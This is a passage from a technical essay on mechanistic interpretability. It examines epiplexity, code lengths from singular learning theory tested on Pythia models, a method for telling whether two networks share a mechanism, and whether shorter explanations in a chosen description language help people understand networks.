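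The time limit can change what counts as a good description. A pseudorandom generator, for example, might stretch a 256-bit key into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can describe the output briefly by giving the generator and the key. But if no fast program can tell the output from random bits, an observer with limited time needs almost a million bits to describe it and can find almost no structure in it.

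Another of their examples, Conway's Game of Life, is closer to interpretability. Cells on a grid turn on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited time can simulate the rules exactly. An observer with less time does better to learn which shapes emerge, how they move and what happens when they meet. That account is longer than the rules but more useful to that observer. Someone with a copy of a network's weights is in a similar position, because they have the exact rules but can't follow them by hand.

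Gauderis and colleagues name epiplexity as a direction for future work because ordinary complexity measures assume unlimited computation, which human readers don't have. Epiplexity would need a lot of adapting, however. Its time limit is another setting to choose, and program length still depends on which universal machine is used. The number of steps a machine takes is also a doubtful measure of how hard a person finds an argument.

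Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for choosing training data, with neural networks as the observers. One estimate is the area under a network's loss curve above its final loss. A more rigorous one uses the gap between a trained model and a second model that learns from its outputs. The two estimates often rank datasets similarly. Both measure how much structure a network extracts from data, and more structure is generally better when choosing training data. Neither measures how easily a person could follow an explanation of the network.

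### Letting the architecture set the code

One could also base the description language on the network rather than on the reader. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) derives code lengths from the network's architecture. Many settings of the weights produce almost the same outputs, and a function gets a short code if the settings that produce it fill a large share of all possible settings. A function that fills about a thousandth of the space takes ten bits. The paper describes functions with short codes as simpler "according to the model's own implicit bias". This method doesn't require anyone to decide how precisely to write down each weight.

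The theory behind this, *singular learning theory*, studies models in which different weights can give the same function. Its main quantity is the *local learning coefficient* λ, which measures how quickly the region of good weights shrinks as we allow less error. Specifying the weights to within an error of ε takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. For example, in a model with two weights and an allowed error of 1/256, if the error grows quadratically in both weights, λ is 1 and the weights take about 8 bits. If one of them has no effect, λ is ½ and they take about 4 bits.

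Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points during training. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer values until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the number of values needed with an estimate of λ. The relationship was close to linear over a large range of training steps (R² = 0.98).

Some caution is warranted because the fits exclude some training checkpoints and nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. The theory also predicts a straight line in bits, the logarithm of the number of values, but the results section describes a straight line in the number of values itself. A rise of 0.5 in the loss is large, although the paper reports similar results for other limits.

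The result is good evidence that λ tracks how far a network's weights can be compressed. It doesn't follow that short explanations are better, for several reasons:

- The code in their theorem gives one length to each function, so two mechanisms that give identical outputs get the same length. The schoolbook rule and the cosines would tie.
- λ is a single number for the whole network and doesn't divide it into parts that a person could examine.
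- The estimates of λ rose as the Pythia models trained, so the better-trained models took more bits.
- A network can be easy to compress and hard to read.

### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Some questions about mechanisms don't need a description language. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work the same way, without writing down how either works.

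Their method starts from each network's circuit for a task. They make altered copies of each network by changing the parts outside the circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. Then they check whether a network's activations are more similar to its altered copy's than to the other network's. If the two networks share a mechanism, the copy should be the closer match only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the copy is always closer, the score is 0.

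Sun and Toneva tested the method on cases where the answer was known. They wrote six algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and built 100 transformers for each. The average score was 0.43 between sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method detected degrees of similarity. They also applied it to the name task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models solve this task with different circuits. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

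This could save a lot of work, because if a Pythia model with 160 million parameters uses the same mechanism as one with 2.8 billion, researchers only have to explain the smaller one. But the method requires someone to have found the circuits first, and any mistakes in them carry over. It also compares activations using linear maps, so, like linear alignment maps, it assumes something about how networks store information. It can show whether two mechanisms are the same, but not which of two explanations is simpler, and someone still has to explain the small model in some language.

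### Rankings that survive a change of language

A more modest option than justifying one language is to rank the explanations in several reasonable languages and report only the rankings that hold in all of them. The researcher must fix a finite list of languages before seeing any results, because someone can always construct a language that reverses a given ranking.

In the classifier example, the account with separate animal and colour parts has fewer boxes, wires and weights than the account with a shared step, so it is shorter however many bits the language assigns to each kind of part. Whether it is shorter than the single large matrix depends on those bit counts, so the researcher would not rank those two.

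| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts or a shared step in the classifier | Price of a box or wire | Separate parts always shorter |
| Separate parts or one large matrix | Price of a box or wire | No verdict |
| 40 active features out of 1,024, or 30 out of 65,536 | Precision of the strengths | No verdict |
| Extra feature for "A and B" or not | Separate or joint code for the features | No verdict |
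| Rule or table for addition modulo 113 | Whether the language has a symbol for remainders | Rule always shorter |

In the last row, the shortest table is over 300 times as long as the rule, even without the symbol. Most of the comparisons that survive are this one-sided. The close ones, where researchers most need help, usually remain undecided. This is a real loss, but reporting a single total in bits only hides the problem.

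Agreement between languages can also mislead if they share an assumption. If every language on the list has matrix multiplication as a primitive, linear accounts will be short in all of them. The list should therefore include languages that people with different views about networks would choose.

### Whether fewer bits mean better understanding

If experiments showed that shorter explanations in a particular language are easier for people to understand or better at predicting the effects of interventions, those results would justify using that language, and all of these arguments would matter less.

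Gauderis and colleagues write that compression often gives interpretable results, and cite four earlier works, including Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse transformers and Braun and colleagues' APD experiments. Both of these have encouraging results for sparsity, but neither study compares the lengths of several explanations with how well people understood them.

More direct evidence is mixed. The SAE with the shortest description of handwritten digits had features that looked natural, but this was judged only by eye. Bricken and colleagues gave up on total information as a guide to interpretable features.

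In the clearest case, the longer account predicted interventions better. The six-subcomponent account of "her" failed under adversarial ablation, while the 150-subcomponent account held up better. This is one sentence in one small model, so it shows that a short account can be fragile but gives little evidence of how often this happens. A longer account can also look better simply because it includes more of the network.

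A proper test of description languages would start with many explanations of the same behaviour, all equally accurate on ordinary inputs. Researchers would fix several codes in advance and calculate the length of each explanation in each code. They would then ask people to use the explanations to predict the effects of interventions they had not seen, and check which code's lengths best predicted their success. They would have to measure success separately for people with different backgrounds, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect the best explanation to depend on the reader. None of the proposals, from the compositional framework to epiplexity, includes such an experiment.
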